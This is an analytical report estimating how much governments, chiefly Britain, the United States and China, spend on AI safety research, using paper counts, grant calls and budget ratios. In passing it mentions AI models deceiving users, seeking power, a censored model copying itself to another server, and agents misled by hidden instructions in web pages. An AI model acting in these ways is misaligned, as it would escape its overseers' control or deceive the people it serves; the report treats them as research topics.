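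The second row contains methods for supervising AI systems, including those whose work people cannot easily check. These methods are useful against both deceptive systems and systems that merely make mistakes. Much of the alignment training in the third row makes chatbots more helpful and polite. A breakthrough there might help prevent loss of control, but a company would want the research even if it thought the danger was imaginary.

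Researchers in interpretability, the largest subfield, try to explain what happens inside a model. Their work could one day reveal that a model is planning to deceive its users, but they also do it to find ordinary faults and to satisfy their curiosity. Counting all of it would therefore greatly overstate the work on loss of control. A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a third of the safety papers concern that subject. Under a rule that would include the first two rows and part of the third, 22% of the British institute's posts since March 2025 were clearly about loss of control.

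Most of the other papers are about attacks on AI systems and defences against them. There are 298 on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards. Much of this work aims to prevent misuse.

Counts for the smallest categories depend heavily on who sorts the papers. Silva finds 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk among 2,182 safety papers. The three-conference count has 101 in the same four categories. Part of the gap may be because the three-conference count includes 2026, when safety papers were most numerous. Some of the rest may come from Silva's additional category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, which has 91 papers.

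Conference counts also miss preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. Work on control and deception often appears in these formats, so its share of the field is probably higher than its share of conference papers.

Neither count breaks its subfields down by country, although Concordia AI counts Chinese safety papers every month. So ETO's index cannot show which country specialises in research on loss of control. The United States' index of 1.5 could come from papers on bias and robustness, and alignment papers could make up a larger share of China's smaller total.

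### Who pays for the papers

The acknowledgments, where authors thank their funders, can help to show whether a government had anything to do with a safety paper.

The three-conference count found confirmed links to safety organisations or funders in about 600 of about 2,300 safety papers. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, in 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the second most common philanthropic funder, in only 10. Papers funded by private foundations raise a country's total whether or not its government cares about AI safety.

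Open Philanthropy also gave more than $100 million to ETO's parent centre, according to Semafor. It has therefore funded both safety research and an organisation that measures it. This does not prove bias, and ETO chose a definition that covers far more than the existential risks that concern Moskovitz's movement.

Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no link to the listed safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Companies did not produce most of the other papers either, at least in ETO's broader count, where the six American firms among the ten most prolific companies took part in at most 11% of American safety articles. Universities must have produced most of the growth, and many of them depend on public money.

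The main results of the three-conference count do not list state science agencies, so the small number of credits to philanthropies does not show that governments funded little of the research. ETO's database includes the names of funders, but its safety page does not list them. Someone with access to the database could count American safety articles that acknowledge the National Science Foundation, or Chinese ones that acknowledge its Chinese counterpart.

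A count of a country's safety papers would be weak evidence that its government fears losing control of AI, because a government that funds a lot of AI research will get some safety papers without asking for them. Suppose the number of safety papers has a 95% chance of multiplying if the government is worried, and an 85% chance if it isn't, because the subject has become fashionable everywhere. An analyst who starts out 30% confident that the government is worried should be only about 32% confident after seeing the papers multiply.

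The number of papers also tracks funding poorly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of how the field's subjects developed, finds that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance research, the money came before the publications. The study also finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. That shift could be important evidence about what governments believe, but the paper counts up to 2024 would barely reflect it, because research takes time to publish.

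Papers by a government's own staff are much easier to interpret. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists ten papers that the British institute would present at that year's conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control. If all ten were safety papers in the main programme, they made up about 3% of its safety papers. The state employed researchers to work on these risks, so the papers are evidence of what it wanted to know. ETO's method would count each of them the same in the British total as a doctoral student's paper on the reliability of traffic cameras.

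## Safety as a share of AI investment and national income

The safety share of AI investment is a country's spending on AI safety divided by its total spending on AI. Like the specialisation index for papers, it corrects for size, since a rich country with a large AI industry can afford a bigger safety budget without caring more about safety. But the share depends heavily on which spending analysts count. For Britain, reasonable choices give shares from 1.4% to 25%.

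### Choosing the two amounts

The safety amounts below include only public money, not spending by companies and charities, and they depend on which programmes are counted as safety. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the British package of October 2026 as largely geared towards health and security threats from AI, but only about a fifth of it goes to the AI Security Institute.

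The AI amount can be public AI research, all public spending on AI, private investment, or the cost of building data centres.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI research | $4.2 billion (fiscal 2025) | – | $330 million (2026/27) | – |
| Public AI contracts, 2024 | $0.8 billion | – | $0.45 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion | $15 billion |
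| Number of data centres | 5,427 | 449 | about 525 | about 525 in Germany |
| GDP, rounded | $31 trillion | $20 trillion | $4 trillion | $21 trillion |

The contract and investment figures come from Stanford HAI. Its EU figures cover Europe without Britain, so they may include a few non-EU countries.

The American research figure of $4.2 billion comes from the *Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. About $2.4 billion of it is for projects mainly about AI. The rest is the AI part of other projects, and more than half of that comes from the National Institutes of Health. For fiscal 2026 the supplement lists $2.8 billion, but this is the amount the president requested, not what Congress provided. Using it would raise the American safety share by almost half, even though safety spending would be unchanged.

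Official counts can differ even on whether AI funding is rising or falling. NITRD lists $825 million for AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2024 and a request for $517 million in 2026, a fall of 37%. The NSF's own table lists $636 million and $655 million for the same years, a rise of 3%.

The British research figure is the sum of two lines in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*: £143 million for AI as a government priority and £101 million to support AI companies. It excludes AI research that UKRI funds through its general budgets. It also excludes £240 million for large-scale computing that year, and including that money would halve Britain's safety ratio.

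Stanford HAI presents American and European public spending separately because the two are hard to compare. The American total for 2024 was $5.9 billion, but $5.05 billion of that was grants, for which Europe has no systematic data. The table therefore uses only contracts. This makes the comparison fairer but still rough, because European contract values are often the maximum a government may spend, while American ones are actual commitments.

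Private investment covers money that investors put into AI companies, not what a company like Google spends from its own revenue. Stanford HAI warns that this measure probably understates Chinese spending, because state-run investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

Spending on data-centre construction is the hardest to compare, because the table's counts, from Quartz, include small server halls and huge AI campuses without distinguishing them. Some projects do have published costs. For example, the companies behind Stargate, an American data-centre venture, plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Even $100 billion over five years would average $20 billion a year, more than a thousand times CAISI's yearly funding.

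### How the rankings change

The next table shows each government's main safety commitment as a share of four of these amounts. The commitments are the rough yearly values from the comparison of government budgets and don't include Britain's October increase.

| Government | Safety money a year | Relative to public AI research | Relative to public AI contracts | Relative to private AI investment | Per $1 million of GDP |
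|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $80 million | 25% | 18% | 1.4% | $20 |
| United States | $10–15 million | 0.2–0.4% | 1.2–1.9% | 0.003–0.005% | $0.3–0.5 |
| European Union | $10 million | – | 1.3% | 0.07% | $0.5 |
| Singapore | $7 million | – | – | 0.4% | $12 |
| Canada | $7 million | – | – | 0.2% | $3 |
| India | $0.5 million | – | – | 0.01% | $0.1 |

Britain comes first in every column. The United States is second by amount but last relative to private investment. It ranks behind India, which spends less than a twentieth as much on safety, because American AI companies raised 70 times as much from investors as Indian ones did. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 alone was more than three times all private AI investment in China that year. Funding rounds like this lower the American ratio, but they are not evidence of how much the government fears losing control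 of AI.

The ranking of the United States and the EU depends on whether AI investment includes grants. Measured against contracts alone, their safety spending ratios are about equal. Including American grants lowers the American ratio to about 0.2%, which makes the EU's ratio appear several times as high, but only because nobody has collected data on European grants.

China has no row because its safety spending needs a separate estimate, but a high rank could mean little. China would need to spend only about half a million dollars a year on safety to match the American ratio of safety spending to private investment, and about $170 million to match the British one.

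Public AI research is the best of these denominators for judging a government's priorities, because the same government decides both amounts and could move money from one to the other. But the institute's £60 million is not part of UKRI's budget, so the British 25% is not strictly a share. Adding the institute's money to the research total lowers the figure to 20%. The institute's £240 million over four years is part of the £2 billion that Civil Service World gives for Britain's AI action plan, and makes up 12% of it.

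The American ratio may understate safety spending because NITRD doesn't report how much goes to security and resilience, one of its six priorities for AI research. This priority includes making systems easier to interpret, control and steer. If it received 1% of federal AI research money, that would be $42 million, about three to four times CAISI's funding.

### National income and exchange rates

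Britain spends about $20 on AI safety per million dollars of GDP, and the United States spends less than 50 cents. Optimal spending in Jones's simulations averages 8.1% of GDP, or $81,000 per million.

Small countries tend to rank high on this measure because a competent testing team needs a minimum number of people and computers in any country. The same team takes a larger share of Singapore's income than of an economy 50 times the size, so Singapore's second place may reflect the minimum cost of an institute more than unusual concern.

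Comparing the amounts themselves requires a common currency. India's safety budget of ₹204.6 million comes to about ₹41 million a year if it lasts five years, or $0.5 million a year at the market exchange rate. Economists often use a purchasing-power rate instead, which is the number of rupees that buys in India what a dollar buys in the United States. This rate is roughly 20, about a quarter of the market rate, so by this measure India spends about $2 million a year.

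Neither rate suits an AI safety budget very well, because the budget pays for both local salaries and chips at world prices. If India split its budget evenly between salaries and chips, the budget would be worth about $1.25 million.

The choice of exchange rate does not affect the ratio to GDP as long as both amounts use the same one. At the purchasing-power rate, India's safety budget and GDP both become about four times as large, so the ratio stays at about $0.1 per million. Converting the budget at the market rate and GDP at the purchasing-power rate would give only about $0.03.

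### When spending rises and the share falls

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on AI, including $10 million on safety. Two years later it spends $4 billion, including $20 million on safety. Its safety spending has doubled, but safety's share of AI spending has fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

This does not necessarily mean the government is less worried. The simple spending model does not include total AI spending, so if research is as effective as before, doubling the safety budget suggests more fear. But the government also added $3 billion to its AI spending and gave only 0.3% of the increase to safety. It may have become both more afraid of AI and more determined to have it.

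Safety spending can fall as a share of AI investment without any decision by the government, because private investment grows. Private AI investment in the United States rose by 160% in 2025, so an unchanged safety budget would have lost 62% of its share that year.

In Britain, by contrast, the same department planned both amounts. The table compares UKRI's AI funding with the institute's budget, first as DSIT planned it in October 2025 and then with the £120 million the government added a year later.

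| | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI money for AI | £244 million | £363 million | £455 million | £524 million |
| Institute, original plan | £60 million | £60 million | £60 million | £60 million |
| Ratio | 25% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Institute, with the increase | £60 million | £100 million | £100 million | £100 million |
| Ratio | 25% | 28% | 22% | 19% |

The last two rows assume that the new money covers three years and that UKRI's budget stays as planned. If so, the institute's budget grows by two thirds, but its ratio still falls by 2029/30.

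The original plan is fairly good evidence of the government's priorities in 2025, when it chose to more than double its AI research money and give the institute nothing extra. However, UKRI lists responsible and trustworthy AI among its priorities and may spend some of the new money on safety. With the October increase included, another £29 million a year from UKRI by 2029/30 would keep the ratio at 25%.

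Something similar could happen in the United States. The administration wants to raise CAISI's funding by 80%, from $15 million to $27 million, in fiscal 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for a programme that received nothing the year before. If Congress approved both requests, and an analyst added the military programme to the $4.2 billion of federal AI research, the total would double and CAISI's share would fall from 0.36% to 0.32% despite its larger budget. The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American, while it expects total federal research funding to fall.

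### What companies spend

Leading AI companies may well spend more on safety than governments do, but their spending is hard to measure, even for the companies themselves. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, is both alignment work and product development. Outsiders have therefore looked at what the companies publish.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then used the safety probability to label each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

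OpenAI's safety share rose and DeepMind's appeared to rise slightly. Anthropic's fell clearly, which surprised Finke because Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the analysis does not establish a ranking.

The decline at Anthropic may not be real either. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Finke agreed that a second version should add it, and had already suggested another explanation, that the teams building Anthropic's products may have started publishing more. DeepMind publishes a lot of research on applying AI to science, which lowers safety's share of its publications even if safety is a large part of its work on language models.

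A more basic objection is that companies keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret. A company might have 20 safety researchers who each publish one paper a year, and 80 capabilities researchers of whom only one in eight does. It would publish 20 safety papers and 10 on capabilities, so safety would make up two thirds of its papers but only a fifth of its research staff. Finke also counted a short blog post and a major study equally, and suggested weighting preprints by their number of authors instead.

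Like privately funded papers, company spending on safety research is evidence of national concern only if the state had some part in it. A company may pay for this research because its founders are afraid, its customers want reliable products, or it hopes to avoid regulation.

Company spending is evidence about a government when the law requires it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Stanford HAI also lists a California law that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Companies pay most of the cost of complying, so comparing public budgets leaves most of this spending out. The California law is evidence about the state's legislators, not the federal government.

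### The proposal to spend a third

In autumn 2023 a group of prominent scientists called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They argued that companies were racing to make AI more powerful while putting far too little into safety research, and that safety should receive comparable effort before the systems became too capable to control.

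Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) names Yao and Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, among the Chinese supporters. It also reports two other proposals from that November. Lee Kai-Fu, who had recently founded an AI company, proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs another Tsinghua institute, proposed devoting 10% of capital to it.

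Devoting a given share of researchers to safety can take much less money than devoting the same share of the budget. Suppose researchers' salaries make up 20% of a company's AI budget and computing makes up the rest. Moving 20% of the researchers to safety would then shift only 4% of the budget to safety, unless they also received a share of the computing.

The main objection to any of these numbers is that the size of the risk doesn't determine what share of spending should go to safety. If useful safety research costs $1 billion a year, a country that spends $3 billion on AI research should spend a third of it on safety, while one that spends $300 billion should spend a third of one percent. A target based on total spending also ignores how well the research works. A government could reach the target by cutting other AI research or by relabelling ordinary reliability work as safety.

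Supporters can reply that a target does not have to be exact to be useful. NATO did not calculate its old target of 2% of GDP from the Russian threat, but the target made it easy to see which members were spending little on defence. A target set as a share of AI research spending also rises automatically as that spending grows, which makes sense if more powerful systems create new safety problems. And when safety receives only a few percent, people can conclude that it should receive more without knowing whether the ideal share is 20% or 40%.

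The reply works well if governments use the target to put pressure on each other, but less well if the target is meant to measure their fears. A government that fears losing control of AI may still miss the target because it disagrees that research is the best remedy.

No government in the table spends a third of its public AI research funding on safety. Britain is closest, at 20% when the total includes the institute. If UKRI spent nothing on safety, the institute would need about £262 million a year by 2029/30 to bring the British share to a third, more than twice its likely budget. The United States would need to spend about $1.4 billion on safety to reach a third, around a hundred times CAISI's current funding. The $100 million that Obernolte proposed for CAISI would be about 2% of federal AI research funding.

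## China's state funding and research

China's researchers publish dozens of papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, but the state publishes no budget for the subject. The money is usually part of larger budgets for universities, laboratories and ministries. Outsiders have to rely on grant calls, which give an amount and a list of topics, and on the papers, which show how much research is being done but not what it costs.

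### Where the money could come from

State money can reach safety work through at least six routes. A dash means that no separate figure for a body's safety work is public.

| Route | Main bodies | Relevant work | Known amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| National science grants | National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) | Programmes on generative and explainable AI | 3 million yuan and 48–60 million yuan, mostly for other topics |
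| Science ministry | Ministry of Science and Technology | Research projects, ethics rules | – |
| State-backed laboratories | Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Safety tests, risk frameworks | – |
| Think tanks of the industry ministry | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Safety tests, risk reports | – |
| City governments | Beijing, Shanghai and others | A municipal safety institute, local research plans | – |
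| Standards bodies | TC260, a national standards committee | Rules on content, data and incidents | – |

In 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong province and Chengdu introduced measures to promote large models and general AI. According to Sixth Tone, some called for research on aligning such systems with human intentions, and Beijing also wanted safety benchmarks. But Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes the policies of the three largest AI hubs as aimed mainly at faster development.

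Around the start of 2024, Concordia judged that the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans. Concordia has since counted many more safety papers, but that count can't show whether the state has begun to pay for more of them.

### What the science foundation pays for

Sixth Tone reported Concordia's judgement but mentioned one possible exception, a grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation announced in December 2023. The call that fits this date and subject is NSFC's *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, a guide for applicants to a special programme of basic research on generative AI. Safety is a fairly small part of the programme. NSFC planned six one-year projects of 500,000 yuan each, or 3 million yuan in all (about $420,000 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar).

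The guide lists six research directions.

| Direction | What NSFC asked for | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge | Tools to analyse abilities such as step-by-step reasoning, and ways to improve them | Slight |
| New architectures | More efficient neural networks | None |
| Training and running models | Cheaper methods, including some for Chinese hardware | None |
| Values and safety alignment | Alignment with human values that generalises well, withstands attacks, and makes models more harmless and effective | Possible |
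| Automatic evaluation | Tests of accuracy, usefulness, logic, harmlessness, instruction-following and handling of long documents | Slight |
| Industry models | Models for finance, education, medicine and science | None |

If NSFC funded one project in each direction, alignment received 500,000 yuan (about $69,000), or twice that if evaluation is included. A single grant from Britain's Alignment Project can be about 19 times as large as one of these NSFC grants, although the same money pays for more of a researcher's time in China. Hong Kong Baptist University also invited its staff to apply through its institute in Shenzhen, so the funding was not limited to researchers at mainland universities.

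Even the alignment project may have had little to do with loss of control. The coin-collecting agent lacked alignment that generalises well, so research on this could help keep more capable systems under control. But NSFC's introduction to the call is about the *anquan* of generated content, and a team could meet the requirements by building a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects however users phrase their questions.

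NSFC's programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI is much larger and looks promising because its subject sounds close to interpretability. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists about 15 planned projects of 400,000 yuan each, six of 3 million and three of 8 to 12 million. The total is 48 to 60 million yuan ($6.7 million to $8.3 million) over three to four years.

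None of the 17 research directions in NSFC's 2025 guide mentions alignment, human oversight or control. NSFC wants explanations mainly for science and medicine, with one direction on chemical reactions and another on diagnosing rare diseases. A method that shows a doctor why a model suggests a diagnosis may not help developers find out whether a model is deceiving them. Scientific applications were already prominent in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). The 2025 guide also gives the programme the national purpose of supporting China's "dominant" position in scientific competition.

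Three of the 17 directions could contribute to loss-of-control research: the theory of deep learning, the inner workings of large models, and the use of logic to make AI systems more reliable. If NSFC divides the small projects evenly among their five directions and funds one 3-million-yuan project on logic, the three directions would receive 5.4 million yuan, about a tenth of the programme, or a little over $200,000 a year. This estimate is generous because researchers can study all three simply to make models perform better.

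NSFC also gives ordinary grants for topics that researchers propose themselves. These could fund more alignment work than both special programmes, but an analyst would have to classify the grants one by one to find it.

### What *anquan* adds to the total

Searching Chinese funding documents for *anquan* would be an unreliable way to identify AI safety funding. In 2023 MOST, the science ministry, offered 375 million yuan ($52 million) for 25 research tasks on social governance and the "smart society", in fields including technology for "social *anquan*", courts and public services. Counting this programme as AI safety would add 125 times the amount NSFC offered in its generative AI call.

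Chinese standards can use "safety" in more than one sense within a single document. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) contains rules that experts in many countries would recognise, alongside guidelines on how chatbots should answer questions about China's political system and history. China later issued its first national standards on AI security, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes as focused on current harms rather than frontier risks. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies, which *AI Safety in China #23* notes do not explicitly address frontier risks. The first type of incident they list is harmful and illegal content, which includes AI systems sharing hacking techniques.

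The same research method can serve different kinds of *anquan*. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, describes a test in which CAICT and Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. They found "sensitive" categories in 6% of the reasoning processes and called this a new type of content security risk. Researchers elsewhere read models' reasoning to detect plans to deceive someone. A government that pays for tools to read a model's reasoning may therefore help both censors and alignment researchers, whichever it meant to help.

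OpenClaw, an AI agent program, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four dangers that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about: hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins, known software vulnerabilities, and agents that misinterpret what their users want. The first three are ordinary cybersecurity problems, while the fourth is a small version of the problem alignment researchers work on. The team presumably budgets for all four as cybersecurity, so a search for alignment funding would miss this work.

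In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that these categories reflect a real difference in priorities. In her account, Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main tension in China is between speed and control, meaning the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen named six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could trigger unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter data management and better risk monitoring, but not slower development.

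Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control." A chatbot that helps a dissident write a banned essay is under its user's control but outside the Party's. A heavily censored model could still copy itself to another server. Research on preventing chatbots from producing banned content may do nothing to stop a model from copying itself, though Chinese officials can describe both problems as matters of *anquan* ("safety" or "security").

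### CnAISDA and the city institutes

CnAISDA seems to have no accounts of its own, so it does not make China's state funding any clearer. Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget in June 2025. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English.

Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection to AI but coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industrial development in a group otherwise made up of people worried about safety.

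Several groups competed to become China's safety institute in 2024. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a national institute that did not exist yet. Because CnAISDA was formed as a network, the government did not have to choose one group. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which department provided it. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

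CnAISDA had no visible funding, but it was unusually direct about the danger of AI. A document from its launch, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, proposes agreed limits that would trigger a warning when an AI system might become a "catastrophic or existential" danger. It also encourages countries to invest more in safety research. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. The document also illustrates the translation problem, since its English version translates *anquan* sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security".

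CnAISDA's known activities fit its role as a representative. In 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

CnAISDA's safety spending is hard to enter in a table of budgets, because zero would leave out its members' safety work, while the members' total budgets would include most of what a large university does. The network itself is weak evidence of government concern, since creating it took almost nothing away from other programmes. The work done by its members and in the cities matters more as evidence.

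The computer scientist Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which acts as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about possible human extinction, so the city is backing someone who takes loss of control seriously. How much it spends on his work on the problem is unknown.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has written a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier risks. One of its published tests has more than 200 questions on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another includes Chinese values such as harmony. A third, which the lab developed with two other institutions, measures whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. None of the seven models tested got past real defences. All three tests are mainly about misuse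 or values, so the lab's whole budget would be a poor estimate of spending on loss of control.

### Concordia's count of papers

Concordia's database is the best source on how Chinese researchers use their funding. The 2026 figures come from Concordia's July report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
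|---|---|---|
| Seven months of 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser rule |
| Six months to May 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

April 2026 seems to have been a typical month. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the output at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year.

Concordia's 2024 report included papers and preprints on frontier AI, which meant mainly large models and AI for science, if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It left out military AI, the protection of models from theft and many safety papers on smaller models. But it included watermarks for AI-generated text and deepfake detection, so "frontier safety" is still much broader than loss of control.

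To find the key groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors usually guide the research. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among those names on at least three papers. If this rule still applied in 2026, some of the rise from 11 groups to 28 happened because researchers were publishing more papers, which made the threshold easier to reach.

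ETO's figures imply roughly 175 Chinese safety articles a month in 2024, about twelve times Concordia's count for the early part of that year, mainly because ETO includes safety research on all kinds of AI. The two also define "Chinese" differently. Concordia's 2024 list of groups includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a US-based safety team from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ETO would normally credit the ByteDance team's papers to the United States. Adding the two counts or dividing one by the other would therefore be meaningless. The 57 papers also can't show whether China is ahead of other countries, because there is no American count under Concordia's rules.

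Chinese output of AI safety papers nearly quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026. Part of this growth is a worldwide trend, as safety's share of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences doubled. Some Chinese groups have worked directly on loss of control, including researchers at Tianjin University who built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness in language models. In 2024 alignment was the most common subject in Concordia's database. Interpretability was rare there, although it is the largest safety subfield at the conferences, partly because interpretability researchers often use models too small to meet Concordia's rules.

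Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about a tenth of the papers. Much of the research therefore takes place in institutions that depend heavily on the state, though officials did not necessarily ask for it. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies interpretability, told Sixth Tone in 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding. He said the field relied mainly on self-motivation and volunteered time.

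### Little money outside the state

In the United States, the private donor Open Philanthropy has filled some of the gap. In October 2026 Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that private donors rarely do this in China. According to EconoTimes, he described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". He attributed this to limited philanthropy and a shortage of established full-time jobs, which push researchers towards universities and companies.

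Donors in China gave an estimated 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023, with more than three quarters coming from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. Even a thousandth of the research total would be $2 million a year, several times what the two NSFC programmes plausibly give to related work. Corvino's claim therefore rests on his knowledge of the field rather than on the donation figures, which would not reveal a few generous donors.

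To fund researchers in China, a foreign foundation is legally required to register an office there or work through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary projects has to go through the partner's bank account.

If Corvino is right, Chinese safety papers are slightly better evidence of state support than American ones, because fewer private donors could have paid for them. But that support may be no more than a professor's salary and access to the university's computers.

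### A rough estimate of the spending

The number of papers allows a rough estimate of the spending that grant calls don't show. Chinese groups write 57 frontier safety papers a month, or about 680 a year. If each one costs between 100,000 yuan, for a short student project, and 500,000 yuan, the size of one NSFC generative AI grant, the total would be about 70 to 340 million yuan ($10 million to $47 million) a year.

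If between a tenth and a third of this work concerns loss of control, as at the leading conferences, China spends between $1 million and $16 million a year on the subject. The top of this range is close to the lowest estimate for Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies and foreign organisations pay for some of the papers, so the Chinese state itself spends less than this.

The estimate relies on a guess at the cost of a paper and leaves out secret and unpublished work, but it is still useful for judging the grant calls. The two NSFC programmes plausibly give between nothing and about $200,000 a year to research that bears on loss of control, which is at most a fifth of the lowest estimate. Most of the research must therefore get its money elsewhere, and an analyst who relied on the special grant programmes would miss it. Ordinary academic spending is also unlikely to include hundreds of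 millions of dollars a year that the estimate missed, because that much money would normally produce far more papers or employ far more than 28 notable groups.

### Small sums and strong warnings

The low visible spending is consistent with what one important state body has said about loss of control. In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Under this scheme, losing control of human-level AI was a "medium-low" priority because its near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology were low, though its severity was very high. Data leaks from industry chatbots, which are common but much less serious, ranked higher.

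This method can push a catastrophic risk down the list even when the expected loss is large. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, far more than most data leaks cost. CAICT ranks a risk lower if it is unlikely and lower again if the technology is immature. These criteria overlap, since a disaster is unlikely partly because the necessary AI does not exist yet. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which a government could begin cheaply.

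CAICT's testing had the same emphasis. It tested 15 open coding models from three Chinese companies and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in about a third of attempts. It also observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

A year later, the Party's journal Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival. CAICT and Qiushi speak for different people, so the contrast does not prove that anyone changed their mind. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which Lee places on the "speed" side of the bureaucracy. The ministry helps carry out a plan under which the use of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. CAICT therefore had an institutional reason to prioritize risks that already hinder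 adoption. Qiushi is closer to the leadership, but its warning is only a statement.

The simplest explanation for the small sums is that senior officials are not very worried. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. When the head of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Lee also thinks the people who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. However, even a government that feared losing control of AI might reject a slowdown proposed by its rival's leading company, because it could suspect an attempt to keep China behind.

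China may also fund safety work that it does not disclose. State laboratories do not publish separate safety budgets, and DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. The Ministry of State Security could be doing the same. The visible total may therefore be incomplete, but there is little reason to assume that the missing part concerns loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell what secret work is for, and Chen's essay suggests that his ministry's main worry is political unrest.

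The absence of a visible safety budget is only weak evidence that the Chinese government is unworried, because it rarely publishes this kind of detail. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it would publish no such budget if it were worried, and a 90% chance if it were not. An analyst who began with a 30% belief that the government was worried would lower it to 25%.

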